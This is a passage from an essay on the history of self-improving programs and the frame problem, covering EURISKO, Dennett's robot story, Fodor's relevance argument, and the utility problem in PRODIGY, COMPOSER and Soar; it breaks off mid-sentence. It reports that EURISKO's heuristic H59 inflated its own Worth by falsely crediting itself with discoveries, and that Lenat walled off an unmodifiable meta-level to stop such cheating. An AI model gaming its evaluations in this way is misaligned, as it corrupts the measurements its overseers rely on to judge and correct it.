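Another way EURISKO avoided tracing the effects of a change was to have units inherit information from more general units. In a war game Lenat used as a test, the unit for a weapon called EnergyGun pointed to a general unit for types of weapon. If a new regulation affected all weapons, someone could edit the general unit without working out the effects on the rest of the system. EnergyGun would inherit the change, and the program would detect it only when it was about to use the information. Lenat called this a major source of power in most systems of this type.

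The scheduler could use the same method by working out the choice each time instead of storing the conclusion "*pick* chooses A". Rounding the scores would then not leave a false conclusion stored, and the scheduler would not need the supporting records that STRIPS kept.

Recomputing every derived value takes time, so EURISKO stored some of them. Each kind of slot had a setting for whether to store its values, and Lenat thought the best choice depended on how often the program read a value compared with how often the value changed. He had also begun to let a rule specify whether a value it requested had to be current and how much time the program could spend getting it. A rule could therefore explicitly allow an old value to save time. EURISKO updated some links immediately. For example, adding EnergyGun to a class of weapons also added it to that class's list of examples.

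Noticing a change only when the program uses the affected information keeps that information current, but gives no warning before the edit. The scheduler would correctly compute that *pick* now chooses C, but only when it was about to run C. The delay also makes a bad edit harder to trace. A general unit may have many dependants, some rarely used, and by the time one of them fails the program may have made hundreds of other changes.

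### Bugs in the control code and the Lisp code

Storing the control loop as units let EURISKO explain to a user which function it was running and why. It also let the program record how long each function usually took, which helped it detect infinite loops and badly built rules. For example, the quick test for a rule's relevance is useful only if it is faster than the full test. Many times EURISKO created a rule whose quick test was slower, then detected and corrected the fault.

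The original purpose had been to let the program modify its own control code, "but this has always resulted in bugs". Lenat blamed an inadequate mastery of programming, of models of learning, "and so on". He did not describe the individual bugs. Inadequate mastery of programming could mean that EURISKO failed to foresee what an edit would break, which would make this a case of the frame problem in the broad sense. It could equally mean that EURISKO did not know which changes to a control loop were worth making. Lenat's mention of models of learning points more towards the second reading.

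Lenat gave more detail about edits to EURISKO's ordinary code, which was written in Lisp. The program had units describing 200 common Lisp functions and about half of its own functions. Two of the Lisp functions, EQ and EQUAL, compare things. EQ is true only when its two arguments are the same object in memory, while EQUAL is also true of two separate lists with the same contents. EURISKO correctly conjectured from examples that EQ was a stricter version of EQUAL. It then tried putting an EQ test in front of EQUAL, and to Lenat's surprise this made comparisons faster. The edit had exposed a small flaw in that version of Lisp, which its maintainers fixed.

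EURISKO also had a general rule that if one function can often replace another and uses fewer resources, the program should make the replacement wherever possible. The rule was flawed because a function that can often replace another can't always do so. EQ is faster than EQUAL, but it gives a different answer when two equal lists occupy different places in memory. When EURISKO replaced EQUAL with EQ in its own code, most of the replacements introduced bugs. Most of the opposite replacements were useless. A few edits did improve the program. Lenat thus saw both of the failures that the rival explanations of stalled self-improvement predict, harmful edits and useless ones.

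EURISKO also found that the function NCONC could replace APPEND and run faster. Both join two lists, but APPEND copies the first list, while NCONC alters it in place. As a side effect, any other part of the program that still refers to the first list now gets a list with extra items at the end. EURISKO generalized from cases like these to the concept of functions that are fast but dangerous, which Lenat considered useful to human programmers as well.

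EURISKO also tried to generalise conditions by deleting parts of them. A condition might require that *x* is a list and that the first item of *x* is a number. The second test makes sense only if the first succeeds, so deleting the first can cause an error. After several such errors, EURISKO produced the rule that "and" sometimes means "do in sequence", and that deletion is likely to work only where the parts could run simultaneously. It had learned something about side effects by trial and error, but this way of learning could be risky. Once EURISKO had formed the concept of Lisp atoms, the language's indivisible objects, it could wreck its own environment by overwriting a part of them, and Lenat found this hard to prevent.

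Lenat concluded that a large program is carefully engineered and in a kind of unstable equilibrium, so a random change will probably produce an error. EURISKO succeeded in automatic programming only when it edited functions represented as units. Each piece of code in a unit was short, and its slot indicated its purpose, its format and roughly how long it should take to run. Lenat wrote that changes made with this information were meaningful almost all the time, whereas changes to large lumps of unlabelled Lisp almost never were. The obstacle he described was therefore a lack of information about what each piece of code was for, which the labels partly supplied.

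### Rules that edited rules

One edit that Lenat followed from start to finish was to a heuristic named H12. H12 had often succeeded, and another heuristic was to generalise anything that had often succeeded. H12's quick test for possible relevance joined several conditions with "and", which EURISKO changed to "or".

The new version passed its quick test much more often, but it passed the full test, which was still required before it could act, no more often than before. The quick test was not noticeably faster either. EURISKO detected the failure, deleted the new version and wrote several heuristics that would have prevented the mistake. One prohibited replacing "and" with "or" in a test of this kind, another prohibited generalising the quick test at all, and a third prohibited changing the main connective in any slot.

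A single failure does not justify rules as sweeping as these. EURISKO followed each one only with some probability and recorded how well the rule performed. The first rule and a variant of the second survived. The program had not predicted the effect of its edit, but the mistake did no lasting harm because the edited rule was easy to test and remove.

H59 was one of the first heuristics that EURISKO created, and its Worth quickly rose to 999, almost the maximum. Lenat and his colleagues were excited but could not see what it was doing so well. When they monitored it, they found that whenever a valuable new conjecture appeared, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers.

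That small false entry could affect much more than the record of discoveries, since EURISKO used Worth, among other things, to decide which rules to prefer. The program relied on observed results, and H59 had corrupted them, so this was not a failure of prediction in the usual sense. More trials would only have raised H59's rating further. People discovered the problem by asking what the rule did.

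Preventing this kind of cheating was difficult because the rules had full access to EURISKO's code, including any safeguards. Lenat finally set aside a small "meta-level" of code that the rest of the system could not modify. This protection was permanent, whereas HACKER had protected facts about blocks only for as long as a plan needed them. McCarthy had wanted the improving mechanism itself to be improvable, but EURISKO could no longer improve the code that prevented cheating in its evaluations.

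Another heuristic, which arose from what Lenat called a "daring but ill-advised experiment", recommended eliminating all heuristics that EURISKO had created. The program happened to eliminate this heuristic among the first, which removed the danger. If it had reached this heuristic later, it could already have lost much of what it had learned.

Rules were also slow to test. Lenat estimated that testing a rule takes about ten times as much effort as testing an ordinary concept, because the program may have to create and test a dozen concepts to do it. By the same reasoning, trial and error becomes slower for higher-level edits, since a change to how EURISKO selected its rules would presumably need trials on many rules, each with its own dozen concepts.

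### Fleet battles and the twelve-hour review

EURISKO's best-known success came in the game Traveller, where it could test its ideas. Players spent a trillion imaginary credits on a fleet of spaceships, under rules more than a hundred pages long. EURISKO's fleets won the national tournaments of 1981 and 1982.

To prepare, EURISKO ran simulated battles that took between 2 and 30 minutes each. After a battle it compared the two fleets and wrote several candidate rules, each of which would have favoured the winner. It checked the candidates against records of earlier battles. If more than one remained, it designed new fleets that each obeyed one candidate and broke the others, and simulated battles between them. When the results were circular (A beat B, B beat C and C beat A), it kept all the candidates involved but lowered their worth.

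This is a good way to find out what a change does without predicting it, but EURISKO could still derive the wrong lesson from a result. Energy guns lost many simulated battles because a ship could carry enough armour to be immune to them. From those losses EURISKO derived the rule that a weapon unable to hit anything at one range is probably not worth having in large numbers. Lenat thought the rule was sound, but it had little to do with why the guns had failed. He described no comparable contest for versions of the control loop. The program would have had to run each version for a long time and compare what it discovered.

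During 1,300 hours of computing on the fleet problem, Lenat reviewed EURISKO's work after every 12 hours or so of machine time, usually in the morning after a night's run. That is around a hundred reviews, or fewer if he ran several machines overnight. He removed heuristics he considered invalid or undesirable and rewarded those he understood and liked. He gave himself about 60 percent of the credit for the first victory and EURISKO about 40 percent, and said neither could have won alone.

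Lenat wrote that some of the flaws he caught in his reviews would have wasted "inordinate amounts of time" before EURISKO corrected them, so he evidently believed that it would have corrected them eventually. Because he usually reached them first, we cannot determine from the fleet runs whether he was right, or how much the bad rules would have harmed the search for better ones in the meantime.

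## Dennett's robot and Fodor's relevance problem, 1978 to 1991

Lenat's morning reviews of EURISKO depended on his sense of which new rules deserved attention. During the same years, philosophers were asking how a machine could have such a sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy dates their interest to 1978, when Dennett asked how a creature with many beliefs can keep them roughly true as it acts. In *Cognitive Wheels*, first published in 1984, he illustrated the question with a story about three robots.

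### Three robots and a bomb

The robot R1's only task is to look after itself. It learns that its spare battery is in a locked room with a time bomb. It finds the room and the key, and because the battery is on a wagon, it pulls the wagon out. The bomb is on the wagon too. R1 knew this, but it never inferred the side effect that pulling the wagon out would bring the bomb along.

Dennett saw the same mistake in the STRIPS assumption that an action changes only what its definition lists. If he carries a plate of turkey to the table, such a planner will still record the turkey as being in the kitchen unless a designer has added a rule that food moves with its plate. Dennett expected such patches to create new problems.

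R1's designers next build R1D1, which deduces the side effects of an action before acting. It proves that pulling the wagon out will not change the colour of the walls, and is starting to prove that the wheels will make more turns than the wagon has wheels when the bomb explodes. R1D1's deductions are correct, and given enough time it would have reached the one about the bomb. It fails because it has no way to put important consequences ahead of trivial ones.

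The designers then teach a third robot, R2D1, to label each consequence as relevant or irrelevant and to ignore the irrelevant ones. It sits outside the room doing nothing. When they shout at it, it answers that it is busy ignoring thousands of consequences, adding each one to a list as soon as it finds it irrelevant. The bomb goes off again. R2D1 can tell which consequences matter, but the labels save no work because it has to examine each consequence before it can ignore it.

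Dennett quotes the AI researcher Marvin Minsky on why irrelevant conclusions are hard to avoid in a system built on logical deduction. Each added axiom permits more conclusions and removes none. Axioms about relevance would therefore leave the unwanted conclusions in place and add statements that they are irrelevant. Dennett concludes that a robot must ignore most of what it knows, and must choose what to use without going through all of it.

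The designers could not give the robot a list of relevant facts either. Gryz (2013) points out in *The Frame Problem in Artificial Intelligence and Philosophy* that the bomb's position on the wagon would not matter if the battery were on the floor and the robot could pick it up. The temperature outside would normally be irrelevant, but at −100°C it might freeze the bomb and make R1's plan safe.

The scheduler that rounds its scores could fail in all three ways. Like R1, it might record that *score* now returns whole numbers and install the edit without inferring that *pick* will choose C. Like R1D1, it might spend the night proving that *log* still has the same number of lines. Or, like R2D1, it might list that result and thousands of others as things to ignore.

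Exhaustive checking becomes impractical as the number of facts a program holds about itself grows. To foresee the scheduler's mistake, a program has to combine the edit with three other facts (the close scores, the rule for ties and the order of the list). If the program holds 1,000 such facts, there are about 166 million sets of three. At a million sets a second, it could check them all in under three minutes. With 100,000 facts there are about 167 trillion sets, and the same check would take more than five years.

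Dennett considered time pressure essential, since a creature that needs a million years to solve a problem is not really intelligent. A program checking an edit to itself usually has no deadline like the bomb that threatened Dennett's robot. It could spend a night on each edit, but it could then try only 365 edits a year.

Better knowledge would not have saved R1D1. Dennett imagines that it knows the exact probability of every detectable effect of its actions. It believes with probability 0.7864 that the wheels will make a noise, with probability 0.999996 that there will be no live elephants in the room, and with probability 0.997 that the bomb will stay on the wagon. It still has to find the belief about the bomb among all the others. Dennett therefore denied that the frame problem was the problem of induction, which is how experience can justify beliefs about the future. In 1991 the philosopher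 James Fetzer argued that it was an instance of that problem, and Hayes disputed this the same year. A program that reads its own code seems to support Dennett's view. The scheduler can still fail to check what *pick* will return, even though its code and list of tasks determine the result exactly and leave no uncertainty to estimate.

### McCarthy's comments on Dennett

McCarthy (1985) responded to an early version of the essay in *Reaction to Dennett's 1982 Cognitive Wheels*. He proposed keeping the name "frame problem" for the narrow problem in logic, which he thought researchers had essentially solved by formalising non-monotonic reasoning, in which new information can cancel an earlier conclusion. He preferred to call Dennett's wider problem the "prediction problem", a name he took from the AI researcher Drew McDermott. That name suits R1, which failed to predict something, better than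 R2D1, which predicted far too much.

McCarthy also had a more substantive criticism of Dennett's claim that a walking encyclopedia would walk over a cliff, despite all it knew about cliffs and gravity, unless it could find the right knowledge in time. He replied that an encyclopedia would not even walk without a mechanism that reasons from its facts to what it should do and then does it. In most programs of the time, this mechanism did not draw strictly logical conclusions. The programs worked because people had debugged the particular facts they used. Adding another true fact could cause a program that had drawn only true conclusions to start drawing false ones, a problem AI researchers called brittleness.

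Brittleness would be a serious problem for a program that adds to its own rules. Checking that each new rule is true would not be enough, because a true rule can still disrupt how the program uses the old ones. McCarthy thought, as he had in 1959, that a person could tell a program facts without understanding much about how it works, but he acknowledged that no suitable reasoning mechanism existed yet.

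As a simpler goal, McCarthy suggested a "Missouri Program", presumably named after the Show-Me State. It would only check an argument that the robot should do something, and a separate mechanism would have to find the argument. He wrote that even this would not be easy to build. The program could also accept a valid argument for the wrong claim. R1 could have given it a valid argument that the battery would leave the room, and the program would have caught the mistake only if it had required an argument that the battery would survive.

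### Fodor on why anything may be relevant

Fodor came to the problem from a theory of the mind he set out in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983). *Precis of The Modularity of Mind* (Fodor, 1985) explains the book's central distinction with an example. If an old friend jabs a finger close to your eye, you blink, even if you are certain that the friend would never hurt you. The reflex has no access to that belief. Fodor called such a process encapsulated and thought that perception was largely encapsulated too. For example, two equal lines with different arrowheads still look unequal after you have measured them.

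Fodor argued that thinking is different because a person deciding what to believe can draw on anything they know. He compared this to how scientists confirm hypotheses, and named two properties both share.

Fodor called a process isotropic if the facts that bear on a question may come from anywhere. "In principle, our botany constrains our astronomy", he wrote, if only we could find the connection. A process is Quineian, after the philosopher W. V. Quine, if the support for one belief depends on properties of the whole belief system. Fodor imagined two astrophysical theories that make the same predictions about everything anyone can think of to test. One may still be better confirmed because it is simpler, or because accepting it would disturb fewer of our other beliefs. This advantage depends on how the theory fits with everything else we believe.

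Both properties are awkward for a computer program. An encapsulated procedure consults a small store of information that its designer fixed in advance, but an isotropic process can draw on any fact in the system, so someone has to explain how it finds the right ones without searching them all. A Quineian process apparently has to measure some property of the entire belief system each time it revises a belief. Fodor considered the frame problem a perfect example of both difficulties, and in 1987 he called it "Hamlet's problem: when to stop thinking".

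The scheduler has versions of both. Whether it matters that C now goes first may depend on how somebody estimated the scores, and that fact could be far from the code of *score*. The scheduler might also have two candidate versions of *score* that lead to the same choice on every list it tries. One uses the same number format as the rest of the program, which will make later edits easier, but the scheduler cannot detect this by examining the two candidates alone.

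In a commentary published with the précis, the philosopher Clark Glymour attacked the comparison with science. He argued that scientists learn *not* to consider everything, and challenged Fodor to find a twentieth-century paper in which any sane person worried about whether astrophysics was consistent with botany. Scientists can detect such a conflict and revise their theories if one arises, but they do not look for one each time they test a hypothesis. In a later reply, *So how does the mind work*, the psychologist Steven Pinker objected that Fodor was crediting everyday common sense with what the scientific community had achieved over millennia.

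These objections weaken Fodor's account of how minds work more than the claim that a distant fact *could* matter, and that possibility alone is a problem for a robot designer. Fodor offered no measure of how often distant facts do matter. He called his book a "potboiler" and said that most of its arguments were illustrations.

Dietrich and Fields (1995), in *The role of the frame problem in Fodor's modularity thesis*, argue that no computer could be isotropic and Quineian in Fodor's full sense. His standard forbids a system from considering only an arbitrary selection of the evidence that might be relevant. But people often learn what was relevant only afterwards, so any real system has to work with a somewhat arbitrary selection. Fodor took the difficulty as bad news for theories that treat thinking as computation. Dietrich and Fields think he set the wrong standard, since human intelligence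 does not meet it either. If they are right, a self-improving program could consider only some of what is relevant before each edit, provided it chose well enough for its improvements to outweigh the damage.

### Sleeping dogs and fridgeons

McDermott gave an engineer's answer in 1987, observing that most AI programs let sleeping dogs lie. When something happens, the program updates the data affected by the known changes and leaves the rest alone without examining it. The robot that takes a tea-cup out of a cupboard updates the cup's position and the cupboard's contents. The amount of work depends on the number of known changes, not on the size of the database.

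This strategy would have saved R1D1 from its proofs about the walls and the wheels, but not R1. A robot that is not concerned with spoons will not check whether there was one in the cup. McDermott pointed out that people also overlook consequences they had all the information needed to predict. The strategy accepts some mistakes in return for speed, which is reasonable if the mistakes are rare or easy to repair. A program that overwrites the text of *score* and leaves its other files alone already uses this strategy.

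Fodor questioned the strategy's assumption that most things stay the same when something happens. He defined a particle as a "fridgeon" at a given time if and only if his refrigerator is on at that time. When he switches the refrigerator on, every particle in the universe becomes a fridgeon. If being a fridgeon counts as a property, this small action has changed an astronomical number of things.

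A logician can describe this effect in one short formula, so the example does not revive the problem of too many frame axioms. The difficulty is to explain why becoming a fridgeon should not count as a change. "Most things do not change" is true only for a suitable choice of properties, and Fodor wanted to know what makes a choice suitable.

Gryz replies that ordinary properties raise the same difficulty. Everyone agrees that position is a real property, yet the positions of elementary particles change even more often than the state of Fodor's refrigerator. We ignore those changes because they are irrelevant to what we do. On this view, Fodor's question about which properties exist reduces to Dennett's question about which ones are relevant.

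Sperber and Wilson (1996) explain in *Fodor's Frame Problem and Relevance Theory* why such changes are safe to ignore. Nothing further follows from inferring that a particle is a fridgeon, but if you infer that some food is refrigerated, you can also infer that it will keep longer and taste different.

This explanation works particularly well for programs. Suppose we call a procedure "roundish" whenever *score* rounds its results. The edit to *score* makes all four of the scheduler's procedures roundish, including *stop*. No instruction tests for roundishness, so becoming roundish has no further effects in the program.

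A program's checksum seems just as contrived, but it can determine whether the program runs. It is a number computed from the program's whole text, so an edit to any procedure will almost certainly change it, and every procedure will then belong to a program with a different checksum. If the computer runs only programs whose checksums are on an approved list, the scheduler will not start again after the edit, although nothing is wrong with its code. The checksum matters because some instruction reads it. A program with a complete listing of the relevant code can search for such an instruction, whereas nobody has a listing of the universe to search for uses of fridgeons. But the instruction may be in the operating system, which the scheduler's own listing would not include.

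Fodor ended his 1987 essay by saying that the frame problem was too important to leave to "the hackers". Hayes retorted that Fodor "doesn't know the frame problem from a bunch of bananas". Hayes's complaint is fair as a point about terminology, since better notation would not solve Fodor's problem of how a robot should decide when to stop thinking.

Dietrich and Fields distinguish the designer's problem of finding a good representation from the system's problem of revising its beliefs as it acts. Part of the quarrel arises because researchers in logic mostly wrote about the first, while Fodor wrote about the second. A program that edits its own rules would presumably have both problems, since it has to keep its beliefs up to date after an edit and may also have to design the representation that its next version will use. EURISKO had begun to design its own representation when it split its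 slot for the parts of a device into several new ones.

### When to stop looking

Sperber and Wilson also challenge Fodor's claim that rational people use all the relevant evidence they have. Suppose you decide to cook osso bucco, a veal stew, for your grandmother because she likes Italian food and praises a restaurant that specialises in it. You don't recall that she once said good veal was impossible to find. People don't search their whole memory before making such a decision, and anyone who did would settle very few questions.

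In place of Fodor's standard, Sperber and Wilson propose that information is more relevant the more it changes your beliefs, and less relevant the more effort it takes to process. If you have a lottery ticket, learning that you have won $500 is more relevant than learning that you have won either $10, $500 or $1,000, because more follows from it for the same effort.

They suggest that the mind starts with whatever is easiest to notice and remember. It puts more effort into a line of thought while its effects are growing, and less when they shrink or stop. Several lines of thought compete, and the most promising ones continue. Hamlet therefore has a reason to stop thinking about one thing when another becomes more worthwhile. The mind only has to register whether the effects are rising or falling, so it does not have to know in advance what is relevant.

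In his later books, Fodor replied to such arguments that people's limitations do not explain how they decide what to consider and what to ignore. Wheeler (2008) develops this objection in *Cognition in Context*. A program that uses a rule of thumb to select relevant facts must first select a relevant rule, which takes another rule, and so on without end. Applying the same rule everywhere avoids the regress, but then there is no reason to expect the facts it leaves out to be irrelevant.

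Sperber and Wilson's method is largely of the second kind, and they argue that it might work for people because evolution and learning have shaped human attention and memory so that what comes to mind easily is often useful. A snake, for example, attracts attention and makes your beliefs about snakes easier to recall. A new program has no such history, so its designer would have to supply these tendencies, or the program would have to learn them from its own edits, including the failed ones.

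They also admit that their method would let some useless lines of thought run too long and end others that had "great hidden potential". It might well stop checking the rounding edit too early. Suppose the scheduler starts with the easiest checks. The other three procedures still have the same text, *stop* still ends the run at the right time, and *pick* still meets its specification. Each check finds nothing, so the scheduler lowers the edit's priority and stops before it compares the scores with the order of the list.

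### What a program has that R1 lacked

Wheeler notes that AI researchers often avoided the frame problem by working in small, closed worlds. If a designer can list every situation that might arise and everything that might matter in each, the problem is "no more than a nuisance". A program's own code is closer to such a world than a kitchen is, because the program can list every procedure it contains and nothing outside it will change them unexpectedly. But self-modification gradually makes the code less like a closed world, because each new procedure or concept can create situations that were not on the original list.

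A program can also experiment more safely than R1. Dennett borrows the philosopher Karl Popper's phrase about letting your hypotheses "die in your stead". With a spare copy of the room, the wagon and itself, R1 could have watched the copy explode and revised its plan. The scheduler can run such a copy of itself and compare it with the old version. The comparison will reveal any difference on the lists it tries, even one the program wasn't checking for, but the program still has to determine which lists are relevant to try.

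If the new version turns out badly, the program can restore the old one, but it may not be able to undo what the new version did in the meantime. If task C deleted some files, putting the decimals back will not recover them. The program also has to notice that something went wrong, and Dennett thought people depend on noticing too. He suspected that we avoid painting ourselves into corners less by planning well than by checking our progress and remembering stories about people who did.

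However, a listing gives the program the text of its procedures without showing how they will behave together. An edit may also damage the program's predictor. R1's designers were outside the room and could redesign the robot after each explosion, but a program that edits its own predictor has to use the old version to evaluate the new one, and then use the new one to evaluate every later edit.

McCarthy, discussing what makes a reasoner follow the rules of logic, remarked that a program can in principle know more about how it is built than a person can, and can argue that it is correctly built. But its actions depend on how it is actually built, and an argument about how it ought to be built does not change them. This also applies to self-modifying programs. If an edit introduces an error into the predictor, a stored proof that the old predictor was sound will not protect the program.

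Dennett came close to discussing self-modification when he considered another approach to relevance. Minsky and the AI researcher Roger Schank had proposed giving programs a stock of standard situations, each with expectations about what to notice and what to take for granted. Dennett found that such programs behaved sensibly while events fitted the stereotypes, but responded like insects when they did not. A human designer then had to add a provision for the case that had failed, because the system "does not redesign itself". He thought the system would keep behaving this way until it could learn from its errors without a designer, and that to learn "swiftly and gracefully" it would first need some of the deeper understanding that people fall back on when their stereotypes fail.

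This combination is discouraging for reflective bootstrapping, because a program needs a good sense of what matters to improve quickly, and it has to improve to acquire that sense. It could still start slowly, learning clumsily at first and getting better at it. But Dennett wrote that nobody had yet offered a workable idea of how experience might guide the machinery that makes the stereotypes.

### Whether a dependency graph answers Fodor

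In 1983 Fodor described the problem as putting a "frame" around the beliefs that might need revision when new information arrives. A dependency graph records which parts of a program use which others, and it seems to provide such a frame for code. After an edit to *score*, the scheduler can follow the links to *pick* and *log* and leave *stop* alone.

If the graph includes every connection, this answers one of Fodor's questions. A procedure with the same text and inputs, and no source of randomness, must return what it returned before. The program does not have to consider whether *stop* might be relevant or examine what *stop* does.

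Glymour's commentary on Fodor contains a similar idea about science. Physicists check that a new theory of fundamental particles agrees with quantum theory. They do not also have to compare it with pharmacology, because particle physics affects the sciences of larger things only through quantum theory. The choice *pick* makes could serve as a checkpoint of this kind. If *pick* still chooses A for some list after an edit to *score*, then *log* will still write A for that list, and the program does not need to check *log*'s output.

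The answer works only if the graph includes every connection, and a list of procedure calls would miss some. When EURISKO replaced APPEND with NCONC, the new function altered a list that other code was still using, although neither piece of code called the other. Procedures can also affect each other through running time. If *stop* ended the run after an hour, a slower version of *score* would leave time for fewer tasks, even with no call between the two. Whoever builds the graph faces Fodor's isotropy problem again, because they have to think of these connections before they can include them, and the connections could be of almost any kind.

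In a self-modifying program, unlike an ordinary one, the choice made by *pick* may determine which procedure changes next. The graph correctly shows that the rounding edit cannot affect *stop*, but only until the program installs its next edit. Over a series of edits, the rounding edit could affect any procedure that the program is free to rewrite.

The graph helps even less with the Quineian part of Fodor's argument. It can show that *pick* might behave differently, and a trial run can show that *pick* now chooses C, but neither shows whether the new version is better as a whole or will be easier to improve later. To judge that, the program has to know what the scores are for. That information is not in any procedure's code, so no link in the graph leads to it.

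## Why symbolic self-improving programs stalled, 1980 to 2005

Whether an edit improves a program depends on the program's purpose. In the 1980s, several research groups built learning programs that added rules to themselves to solve familiar kinds of problems faster. The researchers timed the programs before and after the rules were added, and in a number of tests the programs had become slower. These timings are better evidence about side effects than EURISKO provides, because Lenat reported bugs in its control code without describing them.

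A self-improving program can stall for at least four reasons. It may fail to predict the side effects of its edits, so that each gain brings a loss elsewhere. It may fail to generate changes worth making. It may misjudge results, and so keep bad changes or throw away good ones. Or it may lack the computing power to do these things in a reasonable time. One way to tell these apart is to ask whether the program would have started improving again with an accurate forecast of each edit's effects, a better supply of edits, a better test, or a faster computer.

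### Rules that cost more than they saved

PRODIGY was a planner of the same general type as STRIPS. At each step it chose which point in the search to continue from, which goal to pursue, which operator to use and which objects to apply it to. Steven Minton added a learning component that wrote rules for making these choices. Zito-Wolf (1991), in a review of Minton's book *Learning Search Control Knowledge*, describes the component's method, which researchers call explanation-based learning. The component picked out an instructive choice from a finished run and used its knowledge of the problem area and the planner itself to prove why that choice had succeeded or failed. It then kept the general conditions of the proof as a rule, which might make the planner reject an operator whenever those conditions held.

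Most of the useful rules came from failed choices and from choices that undid a goal already achieved, the kind of conflict that had caused problems in HACKER.

Each rule followed from what PRODIGY already knew, but even a correct rule could slow the planner down. The planner had to test a rule's conditions every time it might apply, including all the times it did not. Minton, Carbonell and colleagues (1987), in *Acquiring Effective Search Control Rules*, wrote that the cumulative benefits of such knowledge must outweigh the cumulative costs of testing whether it applies. The difficulty of meeting this condition became known as the utility problem. For a single rule, the calculation is:

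*net gain per decision = (time saved when the rule applies × how often it applies) − time spent testing it*

Suppose a planner runs into the same dead end at one decision in ten and wastes 2 seconds there each time. A rule that recognises the dead end saves an average of 0.1 × 2 = 0.20 seconds per decision. If testing the rule takes 0.08 seconds at every decision, the net gain is 0.12 seconds. But the planner may learn three rules that recognise the same dead end, each from a different example. Testing all three takes 0.24 seconds per decision, which is more than the 0.20 seconds they save together.

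| Rules in use | Saving per decision | Testing cost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 s | 0.08 s | +0.12 s |
| 2 | 0.20 s | 0.16 s | +0.04 s |
| 3 | 0.20 s | 0.24 s | −0.04 s |

Any one of the rules would speed up the planner by itself, but together they make it slower than it was without them, because they all save the same work and each adds its own processing time.

Minton's remedy was to monitor the rules during use and discard those that took more time than they saved. Only about 20 percent of the rules were kept. With these, PRODIGY solved problems in block stacking, robot planning and job-shop scheduling two to three times faster than before, close to its speed with handwritten rules.

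However, Gratch and DeJong (1992) explain in *COMPOSER* that the monitor estimated a rule's saving from one example and credited the rule with that amount each time it applied, as if rules did not interact. If all three rules in the table applied at the dead end, the monitor would credit each with saving 0.20 seconds and using 0.08, and would keep them all. Zito-Wolf describes the opposite error, in which the monitor underrates good rules because useless ones reduce the savings credited to them. According to Gratch and DeJong, PRODIGY's simplified way of choosing rules could leave the planner up to ten times slower than the original.

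### COMPOSER's silent trials

Gratch and DeJong defined the value of a rule relative to the planner that receives it. A planner's utility is the negative of its average solving time, with each problem weighted by how often it occurs. For a planner *P* and a rule *r*:

*gain(r, given P) = utility(P with r) − utility(P)*

In the example above, the third rule saves 0.12 seconds per decision for a planner with no rules, but adds 0.08 seconds for one that already has the other two. The rule's text is the same in both cases, so reading it would not reveal this difference.

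Gratch and DeJong wrote that they would ideally have an efficient model of the planner that could predict a rule's gain, but that such a model is difficult to provide for a planner as complicated as PRODIGY. They had to measure the gain instead. Solving every problem with and without each candidate rule would have taken too long, so their program, COMPOSER, tested candidate rules without following them. It recorded what each rule would have recommended, then used the record to find the parts of the search that the rule would have avoided. The rule's gain on a problem was the time spent on those parts minus the time spent testing the rule.

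Once COMPOSER had enough statistical evidence that a rule helped, it adopted the rule and discarded its statistics on all the other candidates, because they had been measured on the planner as it was before the change. This reversed the STRIPS assumption that every fact not listed as changed still holds. Collecting new statistics after each adoption requires many training problems. If each adoption takes 25 problems, 100 problems allow at most four rules, and a thousand rules would require 25,000 problems.

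COMPOSER also could not always estimate a rule's value from the record of a past search. It could do so for a rule that rejects an option, because following the rule would only have removed part of that search. But a rule that prefers one option to another may lead the planner down a path it never explored, in which case the record lacks the data needed for the estimate.

Gratch and DeJong compared COMPOSER with its rivals in three problem areas, using 100 training problems in each and averaging the results over eight trials. COMPOSER did best in all three. It found helpful rules in two areas but adopted none in the third, BIN-WORLD, where PRODIGY's own method and two variants of it adopted harmful ones. Apparently the shared learning component could not generate any rule that would have made the planner faster in BIN-WORLD. Progress there was blocked by this lack of good candidate changes,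 since even perfect predictions of side effects would only have confirmed that every rule should be rejected.

PALO, a method by Russell Greiner and William Cohen, required stronger evidence before adopting a rule. Gratch and DeJong's version adopted no rules within 100 problems, so they let it run until it adopted one rule or reached 10,000 problems. It then did better than COMPOSER in one area. PALO's selections were sound, but it needed so many trials that computing time became the limit.

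*Why PRODIGY/EBL Works* (1990), by Oren Etzioni, observes that explanation-based learning fails to speed up some kinds of problem, and relates its success to nonrecursive explanations. An explanation is recursive if it establishes a condition by means of another case of the same condition, for example that a block can be cleared because the block on top of it can be cleared. Etzioni hypothesized that rules from nonrecursive explanations would help whatever mix of problems the planner faced. If so, a program could predict a rule's value from the form of its proof, without any trials. Gratch and DeJong tested a version of PRODIGY that adopted only rules from nonrecursive explanations, and it performed worst in all three areas. The best rules were nonrecursive, but so were many harmful ones, including the single rule that caused most of the slowdown in BIN-WORLD. Etzioni had reported better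 results with a different rule generator, so their result shows only that a nonrecursive proof does not guarantee a gain.

### Expensive chunks in Soar

John Laird, Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom built Soar as an attempt at a general architecture for intelligence. Soar stores knowledge as if-then rules and repeatedly matches all of them against the current situation. When the rules do not settle what to do next, Soar creates a subgoal to resolve the impasse. Once it succeeds, it records the result as a new rule, called a chunk, so it can skip that work next time.

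To write the chunk, Soar traces back from the result to the facts that produced it. Suppose it considered facts A to F, and only C, D, E and F led, through intermediate steps, to the result J. The chunk is "if C, D, E and F, then J". Soar leaves out A and B, which it examined but did not use. This neatly solves a small part of the relevance problem, because Soar can identify the facts that mattered to a conclusion after reaching it.

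*The Problem of Expensive Chunks and its Solution by Restricting Expressiveness* (Tambe, Newell and Rosenbloom, 1990) compared Soar's performance on eight tasks before and after it learned. In the table, a speed of 1 means no change.

| Task | Reduction in number of actions | Matching speed per action | Total matching speed | Chunks learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magic-square | 6.59 times | 0.04 | 0.25 | 5 |
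| 2-Queens | 5.21 times | 0.06 | 0.32 | 3 |
| Grid | 13.54 times | 0.06 | 0.85 | 14 |
| Eight-puzzle | 6.53 times | 0.15 | 0.99 | 11 |
| Farmer | 11.09 times | 0.45 | 5.04 | 14 |
| Monkey and bananas | 6.20 times | 0.83 | 5.16 | 4 |
| Water jug | 9.13 times | 0.57 | 5.22 | 11 |
| Syllogisms | 11.59 times | 0.89 | 10.27 | 10 |

Soar needed far fewer actions on every task after learning, but on the first four tasks each action took so much longer that the total time did not fall. Only five chunks made the magic-square task four times slower.

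Matching caused the delay. Suppose a rule has three conditions: you are at some point *x*, *x* is connected to *z*, and *z* is connected to *y*. To find all the ways the rule applies, Soar has to try the possible combinations. If every point has three connections, there are 3 × 3 = 9 two-step routes to try, but with 30 connections per point there are 900 for the same rule. Matching a chunk is NP-hard in the worst case, so no known method can match every chunk efficiently.

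Soar could neither predict nor undo the slowdown caused by a learned rule that was slow to match. A 

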